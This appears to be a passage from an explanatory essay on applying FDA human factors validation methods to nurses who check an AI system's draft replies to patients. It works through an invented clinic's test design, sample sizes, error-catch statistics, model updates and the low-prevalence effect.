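If a manufacturer does no formative work and then discovers design flaws during its validation test, the FDA considers that the test "essentially becomes a formative evaluation". Fixing the flaws changes the design that participants tested, so the manufacturer has to pay for a second validation study.

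Choi, Kim and Jang (2025), in *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units*, describe a sequence of tests at a South Korean hospital. In the formative test, five experienced staff used a bedside monitor in a simulated intensive care unit. They attempted 40 tasks each and completed 86% of them. Some failed because the monitor labelled blood pressure readings "P1" and "P2", terms they didn't use at work. The researchers also surveyed 72 nurses who had used the monitor with real patients. Fifty-five wanted an early warning score, which combines vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate into one number to show when a patient is deteriorating. The team replaced the confusing labels with familiar ones and added the score.

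In the summative (validation) test, 23 other nurses attempted 58 tasks and completed 90%. Success on the group of tasks that included the new labels rose from 80% to 87%. No change in success rates was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only five people in the first test. The nurses in the second test were less experienced, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

The success rate on the early warning tasks was 82%. Most nurses found the total score but overlooked the accompanying message, and they said the text was too small. Four couldn't find the record of how the score had changed over time, two looked for it in the wrong place, and two found it but didn't recognise the trend. The success rate was even lower, at 74%, for a function that froze the waveforms on the screen, which was also new to the test. Nobody had tried the early warning score in the formative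 test because the team hadn't built it yet. By the FDA's logic, the summative test was the formative study for that function, although the 90% average makes this easy to overlook.

Choi and colleagues attribute the low result to the nurses' inexperience with such scores, and nurses who struggled believed that training and practice would help. They may be right, but the team didn't test this. Small text is a design problem, and the obvious fix is to enlarge it.

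The FDA wouldn't accept such a prediction without new test data, whether the proposed fix is more training or better instructions. This rule is sensible because nurses may not remember new training or read new instructions, and a prominent warning about one error could distract them from another. The FDA also wouldn't accept a promise to fix a known flaw in the next version.

### Two formative rounds at the invented clinic

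In the invented clinic's first round, five nurses try a mock-up in which the draft fills the screen and the prescription is behind a tab. They think aloud, and a researcher interrupts when something odd happens. Four never open the tab. The fifth doubts a draft but can't find a way to hold it, so she sends it. The clinic moves the prescription next to the draft and adds a button that holds a reply until a doctor has seen it.

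In the second round, six different nurses work silently with nearly finished software. The first three all miss a draft that doesn't address a patient's chest pain. The patient mentions the pain at the end of a long message, and the software displays only the first few lines. The team changes the software to display the whole message, and the remaining three nurses all notice the chest pain. Three nurses are too few to prove that the change works, but the clinic will at least have tried it before the validation study.

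The second round also lets the researchers practice. Two scorers disagree about a reply in which a nurse changed "take two tablets" to "take one or two tablets" when the right dose was one. The researchers rewrite the scoring rule to count a reply as a catch only if it rules out the dangerous dose.

Each round uses a different set of planted errors. If the designers knew the eight errors in the validation study, they might fix the software for those cases alone, for instance by adding a pop-up about methotrexate. The nurses would then catch more errors in the study than they would with other drugs.

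### What to fix in advance

The FDA advises manufacturers to define success for each task before testing, and it encourages them to submit a draft of the test plan for comment. The invented clinic could give a dated copy of its plan to someone outside the project. The plan would settle these points:

| Item | What the clinic writes down |
|---|---|
| Interface | The exact release of the software, including the hold button and the full display of patients' messages |
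| AI version | The model version, the clinic's instructions to it, and the records it can search |
| Errors | The eight planted errors and all the correct drafts that surround them |
| Scoring | What each final reply must contain or leave out, and who decides doubtful cases |
| Acceptance criterion | A minimum catch rate, a maximum false alarm rate, and a limit on how many nurses may miss the same error |

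The nurses see stored drafts, so the AI system doesn't have to run during the test. The system's version still matters, because that version wrote the correct drafts and the planted errors imitate its mistakes. If the clinic rents the model from a company that updates it without notice, the clinic should get the company to commit to keeping the tested version available.

The limit on misses of the same error is needed because the average catch rate can be acceptable even when nurses often miss one dangerous kind of error. Suppose the 15 nurses catch 96 of the 120 planted errors, or 80%. They catch 81 of the 90 errors in six of the cases, but only 15 of the 30 in the two cases where the draft quotes another patient's test result. Even if 80% meets the minimum catch rate, the clinic shouldn't launch the software when nurses miss half of these mix-ups.

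### Tracing each miss to its cause

The FDA recommends combining what observers saw with what participants say in interviews to find out why participants made an error. The interviewer describes the error and asks neutrally, "What happened? How did that happen?" Participants may not have noticed the error, and some can't explain it. But interviews can reveal that a problem affected more participants than those who made the error. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. They blame a confusing screen, and two others who made no error say it confused them too. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody repeats the error.

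Close calls give similar early warnings. Baumgartner, Buffkin and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting*, tested a capsule that sends a signal from the stomach to a wearable reader. Seventeen patients made 201 attempts at various scenarios, and 196 succeeded. Of those, 151 were free of errors and 45 succeeded despite errors. For example, several patients pretended to swallow the capsule before putting on the reader. They all put it on within a minute, and the reader had about half an hour to detect the signal, so none of them would have lost a record.

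The researchers, who worked for the manufacturer and the firm that hosted the test, decided that the design needed no changes. They reported that errors occurred only on the first attempt. However, they had interviewed patients about their difficulties after each scenario, which may have helped the patients do better the next time. This is another reason for the invented clinic to save its questions until after the last draft.

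The interviews and logs from the invented study might explain the 24 misses as follows:

| Misses | What the researchers learn | Cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The nurses didn't realise that the test result belonged to someone else. The name appears in small grey type. | Interface | Make the name prominent and test again. |
| 4 | The nurses thought the pharmacy's software would block ibuprofen for a patient on a blood thinner. It doesn't. | Mistaken belief about a safeguard | Add an automatic check, or correct the belief in training, and test the change. |
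| 2 | The fictional record gave the pregnancy in a field that the clinic's real records don't use. | Test artefact | Correct the record and repeat the case with other nurses. |
| 3 | The nurses had the evidence in front of them and can't say why they missed the error. | Unknown | Look for another safeguard, then assess the remaining risk. |

The FDA accepts that a mistake is a test artefact when interviews support this, but if a manufacturer gives this explanation too often, the whole test may have been unrealistic and may need repeating. The clinic should also report its catch rate with the two artefacts included, because removing only failures always raises the rate.

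The retest can focus on what changed in the design. For the mix-ups, the clinic could show a new group of nurses many correct drafts and several that quote the wrong patient's result. When a manufacturer corrects a device already on the market, the FDA suggests also showing participants the old and new designs and asking whether the new one could cause other difficulties. The clinic could ask its nurses the same question after the retest.

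Residual risk is the danger that remains after all practicable improvements. The FDA accepts persistent serious use errors only if the manufacturer shows that it can't practicably reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the risk. For example, it considers the risk from the skipped disinfectant wipe acceptable because redesigning the meter probably wouldn't change people's habits.

Human overseers will always miss some errors, but some of those misses may be preventable. Before the clinic accepts the three unexplained misses, it should consider whether software could compare doses automatically or whether a second nurse could check the most dangerous drugs. It can then weigh the errors that still get through against those nurses make when they write replies themselves.

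### What "final design" means when the AI changes

A validation study tests a final design, but the company behind an AI system may replace the model a few months later. Fiala and Maiorana explain that the manufacturer first asks whether an update changes the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling. In the FDA's example of lesion detection software, the new algorithm changes none of these, so the FDA's sample wording states that the company has submitted no additional human factors test data. The FDA does expect a new validation study when the controller for an implanted drug pump gets a colour touchscreen and new menu icons.

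There is a good case for treating the lesion detector this way. Doctors do the same task on the same screen, so earlier evidence that they can see and understand its markings still applies. If every update required another study with at least 15 doctors, manufacturers would probably update less often, and patients would wait longer for a detector that misses fewer lesions. The exemption applies only to what companies submit, and it may change little in practice. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) expects reviewers to keep asking for human factors results and advises companies to have them ready. She also thinks the FDA may look more closely at such records during inspections.

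However, a new algorithm can make new kinds of error even when the screen stays the same. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends that the risk analysis for a modified device cover all user interactions that the change affects, "either directly or indirectly". New errors surely affect, at least indirectly, a doctor whose job includes noticing them.

An update can even make an AI system more accurate and its users less safe. The invented clinic's system makes 50 serious errors a year. If the nurses catch 80% of them, 10 reach patients. Suppose a new version makes only 30 serious errors, but they are harder to spot and the nurses catch 60%. Now 12 reach patients. For the update to do no harm, the nurses' new catch rate must be at least:

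1 − (old errors ÷ new errors) × (1 − old catch rate)

Here that is 1 − (50 ÷ 30) × 0.2, or about 67%. After a large drop in errors, the catch rate can therefore fall somewhat without more errors being missed, but the clinic can't know whether it has fallen too far unless it looks at the new errors.

The case for the exemption is convincing when an updated system makes fewer errors of the same kinds. But if it makes different kinds of errors, the old catch rate is a poor predictor of how often overseers will catch them, and anyone who relies on an overseer needs new evidence.

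More specific advice may be coming. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life, with separate appendices on validating performance and evaluating usability. The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which is for documents it publishes if resources permit, and had not finalised it by early December 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI, which is the kind of AI that writes the invented clinic's replies. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

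### When to test the overseers again

Manufacturers can already get the FDA's agreement to some updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that describe how a company will modify an AI device and assess the modifications, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Such a plan would be a good place to specify when to retest overseers, because the company would have to decide before it had an update it was eager to release.

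The triggers below are a proposal based on the reasoning above, and the FDA has not endorsed them.

| What changes | Proposed response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes the same kinds of serious error, equally often or somewhat less often. | Record the comparison and run no new study. | The nurses' task has hardly changed. |
| It makes a new kind of serious error. | Test that error with nurses who haven't seen it. | The old catch rate doesn't cover it. |
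| Its drafts become more persuasive, for example by citing the patient's record. | Run a small formative study, then repeat the validation study. | Nurses may check less, which could affect every kind of error. |
| Serious errors become less than half as common. | Test again after nurses have used the new version for several months. | Nurses may become less vigilant as they get used to sound drafts. |
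| It takes on new work, such as messages about pregnancy. | Redo the risk analysis and test the new critical tasks. | Nurses may need different knowledge. |

To find out which row applies, the clinic has to compare the errors of the two versions. It could run the same stored messages through both and have clinicians review the drafts. But as the AI improves, finding its errors takes more reading. At 30 serious errors in 10,000 drafts, the reviewers would have to read about 2,700 drafts to find eight, which takes almost 90 hours at two minutes each. They can save time by reading only the pairs in which the two versions give different medical advice. This would miss errors that both versions make, but nurses already deal with those.

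If updates arrive every month, even this may be too much work. The clinic could keep the tested version and move to a new one twice a year, unless the old version has a fault too dangerous to leave in place.

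## How many participants and how many errors

The invented clinic plans to test 15 nurses with 8 planted errors each. Whether that is enough depends on what the clinic wants to learn. A few nurses may be enough to find out whether a serious problem exists, such as a screen that hides the prescription, because the clinic only has to see the problem happen once. Measuring the share of errors the nurses catch takes many more results, because the clinic has to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%.

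These two aims are easy to confuse. The FDA's minimum of 15 participants per user group serves the first aim but gives little support to a claim about how often overseers succeed.

### Finding each problem at least once

Suppose a share p of all nurses would run into a certain problem, such as overlooking a patient's pregnancy in the record. The chance that one randomly chosen nurse avoids it is 1 − p. If the nurses are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

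1 − (1 − p)^n

If a problem affects a quarter of nurses, a study with five participants has a 76% chance of revealing it and a study with 15 has a 99% chance, but rarer problems are much harder to find. Choi and colleagues cite both figures from IEC TR 62366-2, a technical report that accompanies the international usability standard.

| Share of nurses affected | Chance with 5 nurses | With 15 | With 50 | Nurses needed for a 95% chance |
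|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 99% | Over 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% | 299 |

With 15 nurses, the clinic has only a slightly better than even chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of nurses. Adding more nurses will not show whether they miss a kind of error that the researchers never planted.

### Where the number 15 comes from

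In 2016 the FDA objected to this formula because it assumes that the probability is known, fixed and the same for every participant, and that problems occur independently of each other. Real users differ in skill and experience, and one problem can lead to another. In the invented clinic, a nurse who never opens the medical record will run into every problem that depends on it. The FDA concluded that it would be extremely difficult to calculate a statistically "correct" sample size for a particular device.

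It relied instead on an experiment. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people with varying computer experience and then drew random groups from them to see what share of the known problems each group would have found. The FDA reports the results for 100 groups of each size:

| People in the group | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst group |
|---|---|---|
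| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Doubling the number of participants from 15 to 30 revealed only 2% more problems on average, so the FDA chose 15 as a practical minimum and added that some types of device may need more.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on five people, since the worst group of five missed almost half of the problems. It is weaker evidence that 15 are enough for a medical device, because the software tested was a weekly time sheet system, according to Fox (2015). The percentages also leave out any problem that none of the 60 people ran into, and a problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of affecting none of them. The percentages count every problem equally, so the 3% that an average group of 15 missed could include the most dangerous one.

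Researchers have nevertheless applied these percentages to AI. *Human factors validation study of an artificial neural network‑based preoperative decision‑support tool* tested software that helps doctors judge whether breast cancer has reached the lymph nodes. The study considered 20 doctors sufficient because, according to the FDA's guidance, 20 people find an average of 98.5% of usability problems. That may be a fair reason to expect few undiscovered problems with the interface, but it doesn't show how many of the software's wrong predictions the doctors would reject.

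### Infusion pumps and uncommon problems

In *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* (Schmettow, Vos and Schraagen, 2013), 34 intensive care nurses and anaesthetists tried a prototype pump and ran into 107 different problems. Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* and estimated that the pump had about 120 problems in total (95% interval 112 to 143), so even 34 users probably missed about 13.

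Vandewalle and colleagues applied the simple formula to the same data and got an estimated total of 107, which would mean the users had found everything. They give two reasons why the formula is too optimistic.

Researchers have to estimate p from the problems they have seen, so they overestimate it when some problems go unseen. In a made-up example by Vandewalle and colleagues, eight participants run into ten problems a total of 18 times out of a possible 80, so p appears to be 22.5%. If another ten problems exist that nobody ran into, the correct figure is 18 out of 160, or 11%.

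The other reason is that some problems are much rarer than others. Suppose one problem affects 45% of users and another affects 5%. Using the average of 25%, the formula gives a 99% chance of finding a problem with 15 users. But the actual chance is almost 100% for the common problem and 54% for the rare one, an average of 77%.

The same thing happens with the pump. The spread of probabilities that Vandewalle and colleagues estimated for it implies that each problem affected about 21% of users on average. Using that average, the formula predicts that 15 users would find 97% of the problems, the same as in Faulkner's experiment. When each problem keeps its own probability, the expected share is only about 76%.

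An office software test in the same reanalysis had a worse result than the pump test, with fifteen participants finding 145 of an estimated 382 problems. Both products probably had more problems than a finished device would, because the pump was an early prototype and Vandewalle and colleagues chose the office data partly for its statistical interest. But formative studies remove the common problems first, so those left for a validation study are likely to be rare and hard to find.

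Vandewalle and colleagues recommend at least 20 participants for validation, mainly because their method of estimating undiscovered problems works well with that many or more. *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (2014) argues that no number fixed in advance can guarantee a reliable assessment, and proposes a procedure for deciding during the study when to stop. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* weighs the expected cost of undetected use errors against the cost of each extra participant. For an adrenaline injector, this gave an initial optimum of 100 participants, based on results from the first 20.

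Adding participants during a study is reasonable when the aim is to find problems, because an extra nurse can only add to the problems already found. It is risky when the aim is to pass a test, because a clinic that kept recruiting until the catch rate rose above the pass mark would eventually approve some arrangements by luck.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose all 15 nurses catch the wrong methotrexate dose. The true catch rate for that error among similar nurses could still be well below 100%. If it were 90%, all 15 would catch the error 21% of the time (0.9^15 = 0.21), and if it were 82%, they would still do so 5% of the time.

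By convention, researchers treat 5% as the point where luck stops being a plausible explanation. To find the lowest plausible catch rate s after n successes and no failures, they solve s^n = 0.05:

s = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit. If the true rate were any lower, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Successes without a single failure | Lower limit for the true rate |
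|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 82% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Even if all 15 nurses in a study catch the error, nearly one in five nurses overall could still send the patient a dangerous dose. Showing that at least 95% of nurses catch the error takes 59 participants if none of them misses it and 93 if one does.

The numbers 59 and 299 also appear in the table for finding problems because the algebra is the same. A sample of 59 nurses has a 95% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of nurses, so if the problem doesn't appear, it probably affects fewer than 5%.

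### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Car developers use a test of this kind to assess the controllability of driver assistance systems, meaning whether drivers can keep the car safe when the system fails or reaches its limits. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses controllability to rate hazards. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* (Schömig, Kremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test from the RESPONSE code of practice, a guide for developers of assistance systems. Twenty drivers take part, and if all pass, the developer may assume that at least 85% of drivers could control the situation.

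The arithmetic is sound. If exactly 85% of drivers could cope, 20 random drivers would all pass only 3.9% of the time. But if 95% could cope, the developer would still fail the test 64% of the time. Even a pass is consistent with about one driver in seven losing control. A larger sample with a few permitted failures would be fairer to the developer and could support a stronger claim.

Schömig and colleagues advise recruiting extra people to end up with 20 valid results, because results from anyone who misunderstood the instructions don't count. The invented clinic could invite 17 nurses to get 15 valid results. It would have to define an invalid result beforehand, since excluding one nurse who failed can turn 19 out of 20 into 19 out of 19.

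In a newer code for automated driving, the European car makers' research council (EUCAR, 2022) asks developers whether drivers respond when they have to take back control, and whether tests with drivers or expert assessments can confirm controllability. The code's section on the subject gives no sample size.

### Why 15 nurses with 8 errors are not 120 results

In the driving test, each driver contributes one pass or fail. In the invented study, each nurse contributes eight results. The 120 results in total are not independent, because a careful nurse tends to catch most of the errors she is shown and a hurried one tends to miss several.

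If every nurse caught either all eight errors or none, the seven errors after the first would add no information, and the study would contain only 15 independent results. If nurses didn't differ at all, it would contain 120. The within-person correlation, r, ranges from 1 in the first case to 0 in the second.

The correlation determines how much uncertainty the repeated results add. Let v be the variance of a single result, a measure of how much it varies by chance. If a nurse's m results were independent, the variance of their total would be mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results, which makes the total variance:

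mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part in brackets is called the design effect. With eight errors and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. The 120 results then give about as much information as 120 ÷ 2.4, or 50, independent ones.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but it isn't extreme. If nurses catch 80% of errors on average, a correlation of 0.2 means their individual catch rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The clinic could estimate the correlation from its own results, though with 15 nurses the estimate would be rough.

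The design effect also shows how to spend the same number of results better:

| Nurses | Errors per nurse | Total results | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 120 | 50 |
| 15 | 16 | 240 | 60 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 75 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 100 |

Doubling the number of errors per nurse adds little. With this correlation, 15 nurses can never provide more information than 75 independent results, however many errors each nurse sees. Adding nurses helps much more, but each one needs recruiting, training and a paid session, so a study that used many nurses with two errors each would be expensive.

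### Errors are a sample too

The eight planted errors stand for all the similar mistakes the AI system could make. The same nurses might have a quite different catch rate with another set of errors.

In the earlier invented example, nurses catch 50% of the two mix-ups between patients and 90% of the other six errors, or 80% overall. If the researchers had happened to plant four mix-ups among the eight errors, the overall catch rate would have been 70%. With none, it would have been 90%. Testing 1,500 nurses on the same eight errors wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of errors.

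Radiology researchers face the same difficulty when they test whether a new tool helps doctors read scans, and they handle it with multi-reader, multi-case studies. Several radiologists (the readers) interpret the same set of scans (the cases), often both with and without the tool. The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as random samples, so its margin of error allows for the different results that other radiologists might get with other scans. If the analysis treated the scans as fixed, its conclusion would apply only to those scans.

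For the clinic, a simple version of this calculation is:

variance of the catch rate = N ÷ (number of nurses) + E ÷ (number of different errors) + R ÷ (number of results)

N is the variance between nurses, E is the variance between errors, and R is the remaining variance. In the invented result, with a within-person correlation of 0.2, N is about 0.032, E about 0.026 and R about 0.102. The variance of the catch rate is then roughly 0.0021 + 0.0032 + 0.0009, or 0.0062. The standard error is the square root of this, about 8 percentage points.

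The clinic's confidence in its 80% depends heavily on which of these sources of variation it admits:

| How the clinic analyses the 120 results | Standard error | Lower 95% limit for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| As 120 independent results | 4 points | 74% |
| Allowing for differences between nurses | 6 points | 70% |
| Allowing for differences between nurses and between errors | 8 points | 66% |

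More than half of the variance in the last row comes from having only eight errors. The clinic could lower the standard error to about 6.4 points without recruiting more nurses, by preparing 24 errors and giving each nurse a different selection of eight. Doubling the number of nurses to 30 and keeping the same eight errors would lower it only to about 6.8.

However, only five nurses would then encounter each error, instead of 15. If a quarter of nurses would miss a particular error, the chance of seeing at least one miss would fall from 99% to 76%. Using a wider selection of errors gives a better measure of the catch rate but makes it harder to find out what is wrong with each one.

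In practice, statisticians would probably use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the differences among nurses and the differences among errors at the same time. In device testing, *An extended protocol for usability validation of medical devices* (2017) lists such models among the topics of a study that followed users over time and found strong differences in performance between designs.

A statistical model can't correct for a biased choice of errors. The clinic deliberately picks dangerous errors and includes rare ones, so they aren't a random sample of the AI system's errors. The margin of error applies only to other errors of the same kinds in the same proportions. To estimate how many errors get past the nurses in a year, the clinic would have to weight the catch rate for each kind by how often that kind occurs.

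### Whether to set a numerical pass mark

The FDA would object to many of these calculations. It sets no passing percentage, describes validation as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", and doesn't expect researchers to measure how often an error occurs.

Israelski, who was director of human factors at the drug company AbbVie, explains the practical reason in *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*. A manufacturer might set a target of having 90% of new users program an infusion pump in under five minutes. Some companies "tried to game the system" by announcing that they had beaten such targets without explaining the remaining risk from the failures. Israelski points out that the FDA expects statistical criteria elsewhere, such as for sterility and drug stability, but he estimates that testing users on the model of a clinical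 trial would take hundreds or thousands of participants.

A pass mark can also be almost meaningless if the statistical test favours the manufacturer. Israelski distinguishes an optimistic test, which assumes that the product meets its target until the data contradict this, from a pessimistic one, which assumes that it doesn't. In his optimistic example, a product with a target success rate of 90% passes even if four of the 15 participants fail. A product that only 70% of people can use would pass about half the time.

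He offers that example only for tasks where safety isn't at stake. For a pessimistic test, he suggests more than 50 to 80 people, and he warns that even a study with no failures may not prove good usability. An oversight study should still be pessimistic, because the clinic wants to rely on its nurses to protect patients. It needs evidence that they catch enough errors, rather than just a lack of evidence that they don't.

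The FDA's position makes sense when a manufacturer can prevent most dangerous use errors through design. Overseers will miss some errors under any design, so the clinic still needs a number. The clinic can guard against the gaming that Israelski describes by requiring an explanation of every miss, even when the number is good enough.

### What small studies are good for

Even if testing 15 nurses can't prove a high catch rate, it can show a clinic why nurses miss errors. Sometimes the cause is obvious once someone has seen it.

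Bavinck, Schols and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring FVIII Activity and Thrombin Generation Simultaneously*, watched seven health workers use a mock-up of a blood test for people with haemophilia. Five of them disposed of the used parts incorrectly, mainly because the test card, with the blood tube attached, didn't fit into a standard American medical waste container. Measuring the card and the container would confirm this without a larger sample.

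In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* (2026), Wan, Zhang and colleagues had 12 nurses carry out 12 tasks with a pump and recorded 36 failed operations. Nine occurred when nurses had to set a volume and a duration, a task that took some of them a long time because they didn't understand the terms on the screen. Thirteen occurred while nurses were attaching the pump to its stand, so at least one of the 12 must have failed more than once on that task. The 36 failures are therefore weaker evidence of how common failure is than 36 failures by different nurses would be, though they are still a useful list of things to fix.

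Small studies can also show convincingly that an arrangement is bad. Schömig and colleagues tested a sparse dashboard display on 16 drivers, and 88% misunderstood their responsibilities in at least one way. Even with a generous allowance for chance, most drivers would misunderstand them too. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, no more than seven of the 20 doctors caught any given error, so a true catch rate above about 56% is implausible for any of the errors.

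But this defence of small studies works best when participants miss errors. If all 15 nurses catch an error, there are no misses to explain and the statistical evidence is weak, yet this is the result a clinic will be most eager to act on. Some causes are also harder to confirm than a physical one, such as the size of a waste container. If two nurses say they trusted the draft because it sounded confident, the researchers have a plausible explanation but don't know how many other nurses it applies to. A small study is still worth doing if the clinic limits its claims to what the sample can support.

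### A plan for the invented clinic

The clinic keeps its 15 nurses and gives them all the same eight errors. This is the better choice for a first validation study because all 15 nurses see each error, which makes a serious weakness likely to show. The margin of error around the catch rate will be wide, so the clinic chooses a modest claim to test.

The clinic writes down these acceptance criteria before the study:

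| Measure | Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | The lower 95% limit, allowing for differences between nurses and between errors, is above 60%. | Below 60%, more serious errors would reach patients than when nurses wrote every reply themselves. |
| Misses of a single error | No more than 6 of the 15 nurses miss the same error. | A good average could hide one dangerous weakness. |
| False alarm rate | Nurses wrongly reject or change no more than 10% of correct drafts. | At two minutes each, 10% would already cost about 33 hours a year. |
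| Causes | The researchers investigate every miss, and the clinic fixes and retests any dangerous flaw in the design. | A good score doesn't excuse a preventable error. |

With the variation assumed above, the nurses would have to catch about 90 of the 120 errors, or 75%, to meet the first criterion. They have roughly a three in four chance of doing so if their true catch rate is 80%, and about a 6% chance if it is 60%.

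The limit is six misses out of 15, even for an error that could kill someone, because a limit of four would often fail a good arrangement by chance. If nurses truly caught each error 80% of the time, at least one of the eight errors would exceed that lower limit in as many as three in four studies. With a limit of six, this would happen in at most about one in seven. Exceeding the limit fails the arrangement automatically, but the clinic still has to deal with the causes of misses within it.

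If the study meets all four criteria, the clinic can let its general nurses check drafts from the tested version during the day. It can say that they probably catch more than 60% of serious errors like the ones in the study, and that patients are probably no worse off than when nurses wrote the replies. If the nurses catch exactly 90 errors, the clinic shouldn't promise that they will catch 75% in future or double their workload based on that figure.

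To claim a catch rate of at least 90%, the clinic would need a much larger study. Suppose the true rate is 95% and the results are correlated as before. For an 80% chance of passing, the clinic would need about 75 nurses, each checking 8 errors from a collection of about 100. It employs only 25, so it would have to run the study with other clinics that use the same system.

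## How realistic the test must be

The invented clinic wants to use the catch rate from a simulated inbox to predict how many serious errors will reach real patients. Even with suitable nurses and well-chosen planted errors, the prediction will be wrong if nurses check drafts differently in the simulation. A realistic test reproduces the conditions that could change the catch rate. These may include interruptions such as a ringing telephone, but the clinic can ignore details such as the colour of the walls.

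The FDA lets the risk analysis determine how realistic test conditions must be for the results to apply to actual use. If dim light, distractions or several simultaneous alarms might affect users, the test should include them. If users could phone a help line at work, participants can have one too, but the person who answers shouldn't sit in the room or guide them through the task.

For the clinic, these differences probably matter most:

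| Condition | At work | In a convenient study | Likely effect on the measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error frequency | 1 serious error in 200 drafts | 8 in 40 | Too high |
| Session length | A whole shift | 80 minutes | Too high, because attention has less time to drift |
| Workload and interruptions | Phone calls, and patients at the desk | A quiet room | Too high |
| Time pressure | A queue of unanswered messages | As long as the nurse likes | Too high |
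| Stakes | A patient could die. | Nobody can come to harm. | Too low, if she cares less |
| Being tested | Nobody is watching. | She expects errors, and an observer takes notes. | Too high |
| Information | She may know the patient and can ask a colleague. | A fictional record | Too low |

The last column is mostly informed guesswork. On the effect of being watched, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming people during a visual search improved their overall detection, but they still tended to miss rare targets. That tendency has been studied far more than any other row of the table.

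### Why frequent errors could inflate the catch rate

The main argument that studies overstate the catch rate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Studies show overseers errors much more often than their work does.
2. People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare.
3. Checking AI outputs is similar enough to the searches in which researchers have observed this.
4. Therefore, overseers will catch a smaller share of errors at work than they did in the study.

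The first premise is almost always true. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 4 of 18 drafts. A study with 8 errors in 40 drafts would have an error rate 40 times that of the invented clinic.

There is strong evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people look for banned items in simulated X-ray images of luggage. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of items that people missed rose fourfold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may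 be somewhat exaggerated. Few of the experiments used targets as rare as the clinic's errors, and most of the "rare" conditions had a target in 2% to 5% of trials.

Data from a phone game about airport security cover much rarer targets. Players looked for 78 kinds of banned item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players aren't professional screeners, and some of the rare items may have been harder to see for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that detection may depend on how rare each kind of error is. If the clinic's AI system confuses two patients once in 50,000 drafts, nurses could be good at finding wrong doses and still miss the mix-up.

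The third premise is the weakest. In most of the experiments, people had to find something in a picture, whereas a nurse reads a text and decides whether it is safe. When people sort items into categories, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants received no feedback and gradually widened a category as its members became rarer. A nurse who rarely sees a dangerous draft might likewise start objecting to harmless ones. The argument is therefore more convincing for errors that a nurse has to look for, such as a dose that contradicts the prescription, than for advice she would read anyway and has to judge.

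A direct test would randomly assign overseers to AI systems that make errors at different rates. The heart-recording experiment by Schlicker and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy, but the system got worse in a fixed order. It was also wrong at least once in every ten recordings, so the experiment can't show what happens at 1 error in 200.

### What changes when targets are rare

Caruso and colleagues found that rarity mainly raises people's threshold for reporting a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. It had no consistent effect on d′, which measures how well they can tell targets from everything else. If the same applies to the nurses, a study in which AI errors are frequent could measure their d′ correctly but badly misestimate their catch rate.

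The clinic could use this to check its result after the launch. Suppose the nurses in the study catch 80% of the planted errors and wrongly reject or change 10% of correct drafts. Their d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. In daily work the clinic can't see the catch rate, but it can estimate the false alarm rate by reviewing the drafts that nurses reject or change. If that rate is only 2%, the nurses have become more reluctant to object. If d′ is unchanged, the z value of their catch rate would be 2.12 − 2.05 = 0.07, or a catch rate of about 53%.

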